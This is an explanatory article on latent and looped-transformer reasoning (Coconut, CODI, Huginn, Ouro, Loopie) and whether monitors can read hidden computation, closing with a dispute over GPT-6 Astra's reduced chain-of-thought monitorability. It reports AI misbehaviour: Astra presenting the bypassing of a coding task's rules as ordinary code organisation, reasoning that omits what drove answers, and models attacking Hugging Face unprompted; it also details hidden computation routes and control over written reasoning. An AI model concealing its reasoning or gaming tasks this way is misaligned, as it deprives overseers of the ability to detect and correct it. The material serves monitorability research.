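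The researchers stopped the model's reasoning after zero to five thoughts and compared each answer with the one it gave after all six. In one problem, Baldur fetches 5 pails of water every morning and 6 every afternoon, and each pail holds 5 litres. The model answered 85 after zero thoughts or one, 55 after two, 165 after three, and 55 again after four or more.

On GSM8k, Coconut needed 69% of its thoughts to settle on an answer and CODI needed 54%, while the model that reasoned in words needed 99% of its steps. On the two logic datasets, neither latent model needed more than 4% of its thoughts. Both models nearly always gave the same answer without any thoughts, which agrees with what Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found for Coconut on ProsQA.

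Dilgren and Wiegreffe later extended the study to Llama 3.2 1B. For a stricter comparison, they trained each model to answer immediately, reason in words and reason in thoughts, so that all three modes learned from the same data. On the logic datasets, using thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with answering immediately. On GSM8k, thoughts raised accuracy by 5.9 points in one of the four models and by 0.9 in another, and slightly lowered it in the other two.

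That is much less than the 12.5 points that thoughts added to Coconut's GSM8k score in the original paper. One possible reason is that a model trained to answer immediately learns to solve problems without thoughts. A model without that training may do badly when researchers remove its thoughts partly because this is unfamiliar, so the drop in accuracy can overstate how much the thoughts contribute.

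### Looking for a known solution

Because the logic models didn't need their thoughts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover written solutions only for GSM8k. They listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for each thought and searched backwards from the answer. For Carmen's problem, the search starts at 70 and looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions. It then looks for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. It succeeds only if it finds every number in the right order.

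Most problems have several valid solutions, so the researchers accepted any from a list of up to ten. They also ran a more lenient search in which numbers from the question didn't have to appear in the thoughts. The table gives the share of problems for which the search found a solution.

| What the search accepted | Coconut, right answers | CODI, right answers | Coconut, wrong answers | CODI, wrong answers |
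|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original solution, all numbers in the thoughts | 54% | 5% | 19% | 2% |
| Any listed solution, all numbers in the thoughts | 65% | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| Any listed solution, question numbers allowed | 93% | 71% | 36% | 24% |
| Best of five solutions to other problems, question numbers allowed | 7% | 2% | 8% | 2% |

CODI's thoughts usually contain the intermediate results but not the numbers used to compute them, so for a two-step problem the lenient search needs to find only one intermediate number. The last row suggests that few of the matches are due to chance, but solutions to other problems are harder to find anyway because their numbers seldom appear in the question.

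The rates for wrong answers are harder to interpret because the search still looked for a correct solution, not for faulty steps. A low rate therefore doesn't mean that the faulty reasoning was unreadable. The search could also start only if the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens at the position where it gave its answer. This was true of 46.5% of Coconut's wrong answers and 49.9% of CODI's, so neither rate could have gone much above half, regardless of what the thoughts contained.

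Longer solutions were harder to recover. When the model answered correctly, the success rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems for Coconut, and from 85% to 20% for CODI, though the five-step rates are based on only 13 problems for Coconut and 20 for CODI. Some failures came from the recovery method. In one case, the model appeared to add 36, 40 and 46 in a single step, while the listed solution first added 36 and 40. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore consider their rates a lower bound on what someone could recover.

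### Reading without a known solution

A monitor usually won't have the correct solution to search for. In the extended study, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to build a solution from the thoughts alone. They took the highest-scoring whole number at each thought and listed the calculations that could have produced it. To test a candidate calculation, they changed a number in the question. For example, if the 30 in Carmen's problem comes from 10 × 3, changing 3 crosswords to 4 should change the 30 to 40. They tried three such changes for each step.

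On 460 suitable problems, this method produced a complete solution for 93% of the right answers from GPT-2 with Coconut when one successful change per step was enough, and for 67% when all three had to succeed. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model had skipped steps there. This limits the method's use for oversight, since a reader needs the reasoning most when something has gone wrong.

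The method shows that a number in the thoughts changes with the numbers in the question, but not that the model uses that number to reach its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim otherwise.

### The same patterns without the loop

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues tested whether readable thoughts are evidence of latent reasoning in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026). They trained GPT-2 on Coconut's curriculum but replaced the continuous thoughts with fixed pause tokens, so no hidden state was fed back into the network as input. On GSM8k, the logit lens found correct intermediate results at the pause tokens more often than at CODI's thoughts. On ProsQA, the spread of probabilities that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as breadth-first search also appeared without this feedback.

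A model can evidently calculate some intermediate results in an ordinary pass alone, and the lens will detect them wherever the model stores them. Aswal and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat thoughts as hidden computation, not as hidden explanations. To find out whether a thought matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts, accuracy barely changed on ProsQA, but on GSM8k it fell from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI. They also ran the models on one problem and inserted hidden states from another. On GSM8k, inserting all the thoughts together moved the models strongly towards the other problem's answer, while on ProsQA it had no effect. The thoughts therefore carry information that these models use for arithmetic.

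### Does the content matter?

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, give the clearest evidence that a model can use a number that is readable from its vectors. They trained a three-layer CODI model on problems where each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For example, a two-step problem that starts from 7 with inputs 3 and 4 has the intermediate result 22 and the answer 39. In two-step problems, they could read the intermediate result with the lens at all six thoughts. When they replaced the model's state at the start of its reasoning with the state from a problem with a different intermediate result, the answer changed.

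Both intermediate results were readable in problems with three steps, but usually only the last one or two were readable in problems with four or more. Liang and Pan say this is partly because multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so the model often doesn't need the earlier results. When they divided by a prime number, which preserves more information from earlier steps, accuracy fell and the readable results largely disappeared.

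Results from larger models are more mixed. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped thoughts between questions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after it. Swapping written reasoning lowered its accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. But the researchers had trained the models to use thoughts on ProntoQA, so the models may not have used them on MMLU.

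*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaced single thoughts with zeros in models of up to 4 billion parameters. This changed more answers on GSM8k than on common-sense questions, and fewer in stronger models. Early thoughts often influenced late ones directly, whereas written steps mostly affected the next step. Reading the thoughts in order, like lines of a solution, could therefore give a false picture of how the model reached its answer.

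Replacing a thought with zeros is also a crude test, because the model has never received such an input. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write most of its reasoning and switch briefly into continuous thoughts. On problems where the model had used thoughts and answered correctly, replacing them with zeros lowered accuracy to 33.3%, but replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered it only to 90.5%. Leaving the thoughts out lowered it to 81.0%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the thoughts make an important, problem-specific contribution. But the small effect of random vectors suggests that most of these answers didn't depend on what the thoughts contained. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only 21 problems, so the differences may not be reliable.

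The lens revealed little in that model. The highest-scoring token at every thought was the one that ends latent mode. On a trigonometry problem, words such as "inverse", "arc" and "angle" also had some weight at the first thought, but they indicate only the topic, not the steps.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, are more optimistic and conclude that latent vectors contain compressed but faithful representations of reasoning. Other work tries to make latent reasoning easier to translate. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a model that handles images and text to turn its latent reasoning into readable steps. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a separate decoder, which recovered every expected intermediate result, in order, for about half the questions. The paper also tests pairs of questions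 that differ in one intermediate value. The decoded reasoning usually contained the new value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in older latent models.

### Why the readability may not last

We learn little about models that need their thoughts by reading the thoughts of models that don't. But thoughts can be readable even when a model needs them. The small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on ProsQA depended heavily on their thoughts, and the lens still showed plausible next steps. However, these models were trained to name the next item on the path after each additional thought, so every thought had to support an answer that humans can understand.

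Coconut and CODI also learned from human-readable solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their results may be a product of this training. They also acknowledge that the lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. A forum post, *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, reports that an adjustable version of the lens read CODI's vectors better when trained on ordinary text than on the vectors themselves. This suggests that the vectors stay close to the ones the model uses for words.

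There is little evidence yet about how model size affects what can be read from the vectors. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 1B, the share of Coconut's solutions they could verify fell by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's changed by at most 8. The Llama version of Coconut also used one thought per written step instead of two, so its size may not have caused the drop.

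Reinforcement learning could weaken the thoughts' link to human solutions, because it can reward the right answer however the model reaches it. It used to be unstable for latent reasoning, but *Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports steady gains from it. None of these studies tested whether it makes thoughts less readable. In Yang and colleagues' model, the learning signal didn't pass through the thoughts, so the earlier curriculum mainly determined their content. *The Weight of Silence* found that a chess model didn't rely on the specific content of its thoughts before or after reinforcement learning, so that model can't show how the training would affect thoughts whose content a model does rely on.

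An experiment could separate these explanations by training models on the same problems in three ways:

| Training | If the task itself makes thoughts readable | If written solutions make them readable |
|---|---|---|
| Written solutions, as in CODI | Readable | Readable |
| Correct answers only, with no written solutions | Readable | Mostly unreadable |
| Written solutions, then long reinforcement learning on answers | Stay readable | Become less readable |

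The problems would have to be too hard for the models to solve without thoughts. Inserting the thoughts from a slightly altered question should also change the answer to match that question, which would confirm that the answer depends on the content of the thoughts. A version with pause tokens would show how much the lens can find without the loop. The researchers would need to let the reinforcement signal reach the thoughts, test readability throughout training and repeat the experiment at several sizes. They should also train a decoder for each model, since the lens can miss information that a trained decoder would find.

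The version without written solutions may be hard to train, because Coconut without its curriculum did worse on GSM8k than a model that answered immediately. It would be easier to start with short arithmetic chains like Liang and Pan's, but they couldn't show what happens in a large model.

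## Huginn: running the same layers several times for each word

Coconut adds hidden computation by feeding back a vector in place of a word, whereas a looped transformer runs the same layers several times before writing each token as usual. The idea dates from 2018, but Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, were the first to train a looped language model with billions of parameters. They named it Huginn, after a raven in Norse mythology whose name means "thought". They considered it wasteful to reduce every step of a compute-heavy calculation to a single word, and wanted a model that could think longer without writing more.

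### How the loop works

Huginn has two opening layers, a core block of four layers and two closing layers. The opening layers turn the text into vectors. The core block then runs as many times as the user chooses, and the closing layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

Here x is the text so far, r is the number of loops and p is the set of probabilities. P, R and C are the opening layers, core block and closing layers. Each loop receives the previous loop's state and the original input e.

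Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which starts from an arbitrary guess and improves it a little at a time. Gradient descent has to use the data at every step, or its result would depend only on where it started. The random starting state makes the loop more likely to settle on the same result from any starting point.

With r loops, a token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, so 32 loops give 132 layers and 64 give 260, although the model stores only eight. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens of ordinary text, code and maths, with no special examples of latent reasoning. The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging about 32 but occasionally going much higher. To save memory, the researchers sent gradients back through only the last eight loops.

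Two earlier training runs failed. In one, the model ended up with the same hidden state for every token. In the other, it learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. Different normalisation and a lower learning rate solved both problems.

### What the extra loops add

The finished model needs its loops to perform well. The table gives its accuracy on SciQ (science questions), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and MMLU (broad knowledge). Random guessing would score 50% on WinoGrande and 25% on the other two.

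| Loops | SciQ | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 47.1% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 84.8% | 55.2% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 55.6% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 57.8% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 59.4% | 31.4% |

When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, its score on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 0% with one loop to 42.1% with 32 loops. A version made by averaging the weights from several points in training reached 47.2% with 64 loops, though some of that improvement came from the averaging.

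Extra loops did not replace written reasoning in Huginn. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told the model to give only the final answer to GSM8K problems. It scored 3.1% with four loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256, compared with 38.1% when it wrote out its reasoning. Huginn is weak by current standards, and its training did not reward it for skipping written steps, but this model, at least, still did the hard part of the work in text.

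### Two loops of 60 layers, or one pass of 120

Huginn's hidden reasoning gets longer only within a token, while Coconut's gets longer with every continuous thought, without the model writing anything. In Huginn, each new token normally starts from fresh random numbers, and loop 5 at one position reads what loop 5 stored for earlier positions. Information can move to later loops and later tokens, but it can return to an earlier loop only through a written token.

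Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs them twice. Its hidden states hold 8,192 numbers, and the text can be 131,072 tokens long. Redwood's approximate formula for opaque serial depth gives 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps per layer, so the depth is

2 × 60 × 86 = 10,320

An ordinary model of the same width with 120 layers has the same depth:

120 × 86 = 10,320

Both figures stay the same if the models write 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If the 60-layer model instead produced 1,000 continuous thoughts, using one pass for each, its depth would be 5,160,000.

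The ordinary model can also compute anything the looped one can, because a developer could copy the 60 layers' weights into layers 61 to 120. The reverse isn't true, since the looped model has to use the same weights both times. Looping therefore gives a model no extra room for hidden reasoning at equal depth and width. The two models need about the same computation per token, but the looped one stores half as many layers, so it has more room for hidden reasoning than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters.

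### When loops share their memory

The calculation above assumes that each loop has its own memory of earlier tokens, stored as attention keys and values. *Memory-Efficient Looped Transformer* points out that in models such as Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, this memory grows in proportion to the number of loops. Developers therefore have a reason to make loops share it.

Geiping and colleagues tried limiting how many sets of keys and values Huginn stores. With room for k sets, loop i uses set i mod k (the remainder after dividing i by k), so later loops overwrite what earlier ones stored. With only four sets, Huginn scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 5.63 without the limit.

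Now suppose a model runs ten loops and has room for five sets. Loop 6 overwrites the values from loop 1. When the model starts on the next token, loop 1 looks back and finds values from loop 6. A result can then travel like this:

token 1, loop 1 → token 1, loop 6 → token 2, loop 1 → token 2, loop 6 → token 3, loop 1 → …

Each token adds five loops to the chain. With a four-layer block like Huginn's, that is 20 layers per token, or 20,000 layers over 1,000 tokens, and none of the intermediate results have to appear in the text. The model still has to write 1,000 tokens, but they could be filler. Geiping and colleagues note that letting early loops read the output of later ones makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

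A model's depth therefore depends on both the loop count and which loops can read which stored values. For instance, if every loop reads only what the first loop stored, later loops' results can't return to the first loop through stored values, and the depth stays bounded.

Huginn can also start each token from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers. This saves one or two loops per token, but it creates another hidden way for information to pass through the whole text.

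Huginn probably can't do much with these routes in its current form. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, changed one word of the input partway through the loops. The answer to the original question faded within about two loops, and the answer to the new one replaced it. The state seems to hold information only briefly unless the input keeps supplying it. A model trained with shared memory might learn to keep information longer.

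Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with two loops, halved its storage by sharing it between the loops but got worse results. They released the version with separate storage.

### How many loops are worth their cost

Running a layer again costs about as much computation as running a new one. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, argue that a looped model should therefore compete with ordinary models that took as much computation to train, which are larger. By their reckoning, the fair rival for Huginn with 32 loops would have 112 billion parameters. Most developers since Huginn have used far fewer loops:

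| Model | Layers stored | Loops | Layers run per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huginn | 8 | 32 (core block only) | 132 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie 20B | 27 | 2 | 54 |

Even four loops may be more than Ouro usually needs. Wang and Reid found that in the 2.6-billion-parameter version, the most likely next token after the third loop was already the final choice 92% of the time.

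Loopie, which Gao and colleagues released in July 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token. It runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, instead of repeating the whole stack. The researchers compared it with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model that took the same time per training step. Loopie was behind at first but overtook the other model after about 600 billion tokens. Loopie nominally performs about 42% more computation, but it needs less memory, which lets the hardware run more efficiently. In further tests, the second loop helped much more than any later one.

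For monitoring, the number of layers run per token matters more than whether a model loops. Loopie runs 54 layers per token, compared with 48 for the ordinary model it beat, so looping reduces the number of stored parameters but makes Loopie only about an eighth deeper.

*Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers have stopped at two loops and how they might go further. In its tests, a 350-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 20.1 without looping and 23.8 with three plain loops. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With six loops, training broke down and perplexity exceeded 1,300.

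He et al. found two causes. The numbers in the hidden state grew with every loop, and the part of the model that selects experts kept choosing the same ones, so later loops added little. To fix this, they shrink each layer's changes to the state, supply the input again at every loop, let each loop select its own experts and carry forward results from earlier loops. With these changes, the same model reached 14.8 with nine loops. A 1.7-billion-parameter model also did best with nine loops, which lowered its perplexity from 9.62 to 7.77.

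Those nine-loop models used much more computation than the versions without loops. When He and colleagues kept computation roughly equal in a 700-million-parameter model, five loops did best, with a perplexity of 16.5 versus 18.4 for a single pass. The looped model ran 50 layers per token instead of ten, but offset this by using four experts per layer instead of 26.

This result is more worrying for monitoring than Loopie's, because the model became five times as deep with no extra compute. But ten layers is shallow, and the comparison didn't include an ordinary model with 50 narrower layers, so some of the benefit may come from depth alone, which developers could get without looping. These are also small models, and the best number of loops for a frontier model could be quite different.

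### Raising the loop count after training

To deepen an ordinary model after training, a developer has to add new layers and train them. The developer could instead train a deep model from the start, but that is slow. A looped model can run more loops with a change of setting, because the extra loops reuse existing weights. Huginn got its best maths score with twice the average number of loops used in its training.

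Some AI safety researchers worry that developers could do most of a model's training with few loops and raise the number later under competitive pressure, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. In that case, a depth figure for the released version would be a poor guide to how deep the same weights could go. The researchers raised this concern after The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

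It is unclear how far a developer could take this. Huginn's ability to answer without writing out its reasoning stopped improving at about 32 loops, and going up to 256 made no difference. Huginn was also trained with varying numbers of loops, whereas Ouro was trained with a fixed four. To judge how much a model's depth could rise, outsiders would need to know the range of loop counts used in its training and the number it uses now.

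### Reading the state after each loop

Because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, its closing layers can turn the state after any loop into a prediction. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, used this to track the model's predictions through 30 loops on 260 multiple-choice questions. One question was what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. Huginn's probability was first spread across the options, then highest on "fish", and finally highest on "echinoderm".

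Huginn made a switch like this in 32% of cases, with one answer leading for at least three loops and a different one leading later and at the end. In 72% of these switches, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Its predictions kept changing for 54% more loops when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. A short research project published by BlueDot also found Huginn's answers changing from wrong to right as the loops went on.

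Cui and Ye go further than their evidence when they conclude that looped models are "a uniquely transparent form of adaptive compute". They tracked the probabilities of four given answers, which shows which answer Huginn rated most probable and when that changed, but not why. Only 52% of the switches ended at the right answer. A monitor looking for a hidden plan also wouldn't have a list of four options to choose from.

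Lu and colleagues looked for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn's loops and found little. They gave the model problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where working step by step should produce the 6 before the 7. In 67 problems that the model answered correctly, both numbers moved up the ranking of its predictions in the early loops, and the final answer usually ranked higher than the intermediate result. Around the sixth loop, the order briefly reversed in most problems, which might mean that the model was checking its answer against the intermediate result.

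The readings also depended on the method used to decode the model's state. At the end of the core block, the logit lens, which skips the closing layers, gave words such as "unity" and "friendships". When the researchers passed the same state through the closing layers, they got the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. At the first layer of the block, the logit lens gave numbers, while the closing layers gave words such as "answer". Someone who used the wrong method at a given layer could easily conclude that the model wasn't doing arithmetic.

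Even a perfect reading of a looped model's state may not show what the loops computed. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a tiny looped model on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Simple classifiers read the relevant information perfectly from the state at every loop, but they did just as well on the input alone, before any loop had run. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore pairs its readings of looped models with experiments that change the state.

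The best evidence on whether looping makes a model easier to read is Wang and Reid's comparison of Huginn, run with 16 loops (68 layers), to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers. Throughout Huginn's loops, the logit lens correctly predicted the model's next token at 15 to 25% of positions. In layers 8 to 40 of Qwen, the rate was at most 9%. In Ouro, it was 64 to 71% at the end of each loop, where the model was trained to predict the next token directly, but only 1 to 7% in the middle of a loop.

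Wang and Reid also used a lens that accounts for how later layers will transform a state. They asked Ouro about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the lens gave words such as "boots" and "footwear", and in the second it gave "Italy", which was not in the prompt. Each loop had to compute this idea again, because the lens could not follow it from one loop to the next. In Huginn, the lens worked only over about two loops, while the lens for Qwen could follow "Italy" across 39 layers. Because Huginn repeats the same weights, a lens fitted to one loop works almost exactly as well at another, so researchers don't need to fit one for each.

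Looped models therefore seem somewhat easier to read than ordinary models of equal depth, mainly because training pushes their intermediate states towards predictions of text. The comparison is confounded, since Qwen has nearly eight times as many parameters as Huginn and the models were trained differently. Comparing models of equal depth also favours looped models, because a developer who adds loops without removing layers makes the model deeper. Any gain in readability must then offset the extra hidden computation.

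They don't yet do that as well as written reasoning would. If the end of each loop in Ouro 2.6B counted as a readable point, the model's longest unreadable stretch would fall from 192 layers to 48. But the next loop receives a whole vector, and the most likely token may capture only a small part of it. Researchers could test this by replacing the vector with one built from that token alone.

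## GPT-6 Astra: a deployed model whose reasoning became harder to monitor

Outside researchers can examine only small looped models. In September 2026, a news report started a public dispute over looping by claiming that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable release up to then. OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is still unclear how much looping had to do with that.

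### The report and OpenAI's reply

On September 1, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development told The Information that the technique was recurrent depth, also called looping, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026).

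AI safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt said that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July, investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

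Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a "computation graph" (the network of operations a model carries out) whose depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable anyway, for reasons independent of architecture. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and Greenblatt both co-wrote the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to report effects like this one.

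OpenAI released Astra on September 3, along with a system card, a long document about the model's capabilities and safety. The main claims in the dispute don't all have equal support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information reported it. Pachocki did not deny it, and Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping. |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki stated it. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the same post. |
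| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI measured it and published the results. |
| Astra uses only a few loops | Outsiders inferred it from Pachocki's statement. |
| Looping caused part of the decline | Outsiders inferred it from what looping does and from the timing. |

### How much less a monitor can see

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol uses the company's monitorability tests from 2025, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. OpenAI varied what the monitor could see and scored it with g-mean²:

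| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains of thought |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Significantly lower at most lengths |

OpenAI plots these scores against the amount of text the model produced, so there is no single figure for the drop. The drop is largest when both models run at medium reasoning effort, where Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test. At that setting, Astra's chains of thought are much shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty.

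OpenAI attributes most of the decline to this shortening. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad behaviour when the chain of thought is long and 40% when it is short, whichever model wrote it. If 80% of Sol's chains of thought are long, the monitor catches 80% of Sol's bad behaviour. If only 40% of Astra's are long, it catches 60% of Astra's. The monitor does worse on Astra only because more of Astra's chains of thought are short.

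The results roughly fit this pattern. In three test environments, including one where a coding task is impossible without cheating, most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. In two others, "Destructive Actions" and "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", Astra remained harder to monitor. There, OpenAI's change to the task affected Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that appeared unrelated to it.

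Astra's wording also made monitoring somewhat harder. When it got around the rules of an impossible coding task, it often described the workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more likely to say that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, and attributes most of the remaining gap on short chains of thought in that test to the monitor's cutoff. A monitor based on Sol may also interpret Sol's style more easily.

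Only some of Astra's higher scores for actions and outputs show that it became easier to monitor. On two tests, its final answers mentioned the planted information more often than Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a real improvement. On one of them, Patient Opinion, Astra's reasoning nevertheless revealed less about that information's influence. Other gains were artefacts. On a test of whether the model asks for permission, Sol scored lower at medium effort mostly because its long reasoning confused the monitor in two cases.

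The decline when the monitor saw everything matters most in practice, because that is how OpenAI monitors Astra. OpenAI already monitored tool use inside the company this way, and when it released Astra, it extended the monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools. It wanted to see more of how the model behaves and to add a layer of protection. OpenAI expects many severe kinds of misbehaviour to be detectable from the actions alone. But actions are much less informative about whether a model failed at something on purpose, and OpenAI has relied on the chain of thought to judge that.

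OpenAI adds that its most worrying results come from separate tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol. That is a reason to expect less misbehaviour, but it doesn't make the remaining misbehaviour easier to detect. OpenAI says that if future models show similar declines in monitorability, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

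### More work without writing

Two other changes help explain why a monitor has less to go on. Astra can do more without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI measured the second of these, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both:

| Measurement | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No-CoT time horizon in maths (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
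| Instructions about the chain of thought followed (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |

AISI tested Astra on maths competition problems that it had to answer without writing anything first. The model's time horizon is how long people take to solve problems that it gets right half the time. Astra's horizon is 8.6 times as long as Sol's. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models when it was not allowed to reason, including tasks that require an immediate number and so leave no room to reason in the answer. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a version of Astra with reasoning turned off, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement.

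In CoT controllability tests, the model must solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. One instruction was to alternate capital and small letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to follow this instruction, then did not follow it. Astra wrote out a correct physics calculation in alternating letters from the first word. In another test, the model had to say who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then gave the right answer.

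A monitor can still read the physics reasoning, though it is ugly. The description of the desk is easy to read, but it contains nothing about how Astra found the answer, which the model could evidently recall without writing anything first.

As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented poor control as a safety advantage. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, though it still declines as the reasoning gets longer.

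AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear, although people can generally follow its writing. Preliminary evidence suggested that the writing becomes harder to follow in the later turns of a long task. AISI did not test whether Astra escapes monitors and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

### Did the architecture cause the decline?

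A looped model can still write out its reasoning. OpenAI's system card includes several of Astra's chains of thought, which contradicts Kahn's description of the final answer as the only natural language a looped model produces. Raschka calls looping a small tweak that adds hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do. A model with more hidden computation may need fewer written steps, but Raschka expects the same effect from making a model bigger.

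The comparison with ordinary layers is sound, but it shows only that looping is no worse than ordinary layers at the same depth. If Astra is much deeper than Sol, the extra depth, whether from loops or new layers, could still have made Astra harder to monitor.

We can't tell from Pachocki's figure how much deeper Astra is than Sol, because he compared both with GPT-4, a model from 2023. "Within a factor of two" means anything from half to twice GPT-4's depth. Astra and Sol could be equally deep, or Astra could be four times as deep if Sol is at the bottom of that range and Astra at the top.

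How large a doubling would be also depends on the comparison. At the growth rate of 22% a year that Sheffield and colleagues expect, depth doubles in

log 2 ÷ log 1.22 ≈ 3.5 years

Astra was released about three and a half years after GPT-4, so a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would fit the trend. But if Astra is twice as deep as Sol, OpenAI increased depth in one step by as much as the trend would predict for three and a half years.

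Doubling a model's depth could have a large effect on what it can do without writing out its reasoning. Researchers found that no-CoT time horizons in open models doubled with roughly every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. If that held for Astra, doubling its depth would multiply its horizon by about six, not far from the 8.6-fold increase that AISI measured. This is a very rough guide, because the deeper open models differed from the shallower ones in other ways, the researchers aren't confident in the figure, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one.

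OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the increase in CoT controllability, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training. Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, publicly attributed the whole decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture.

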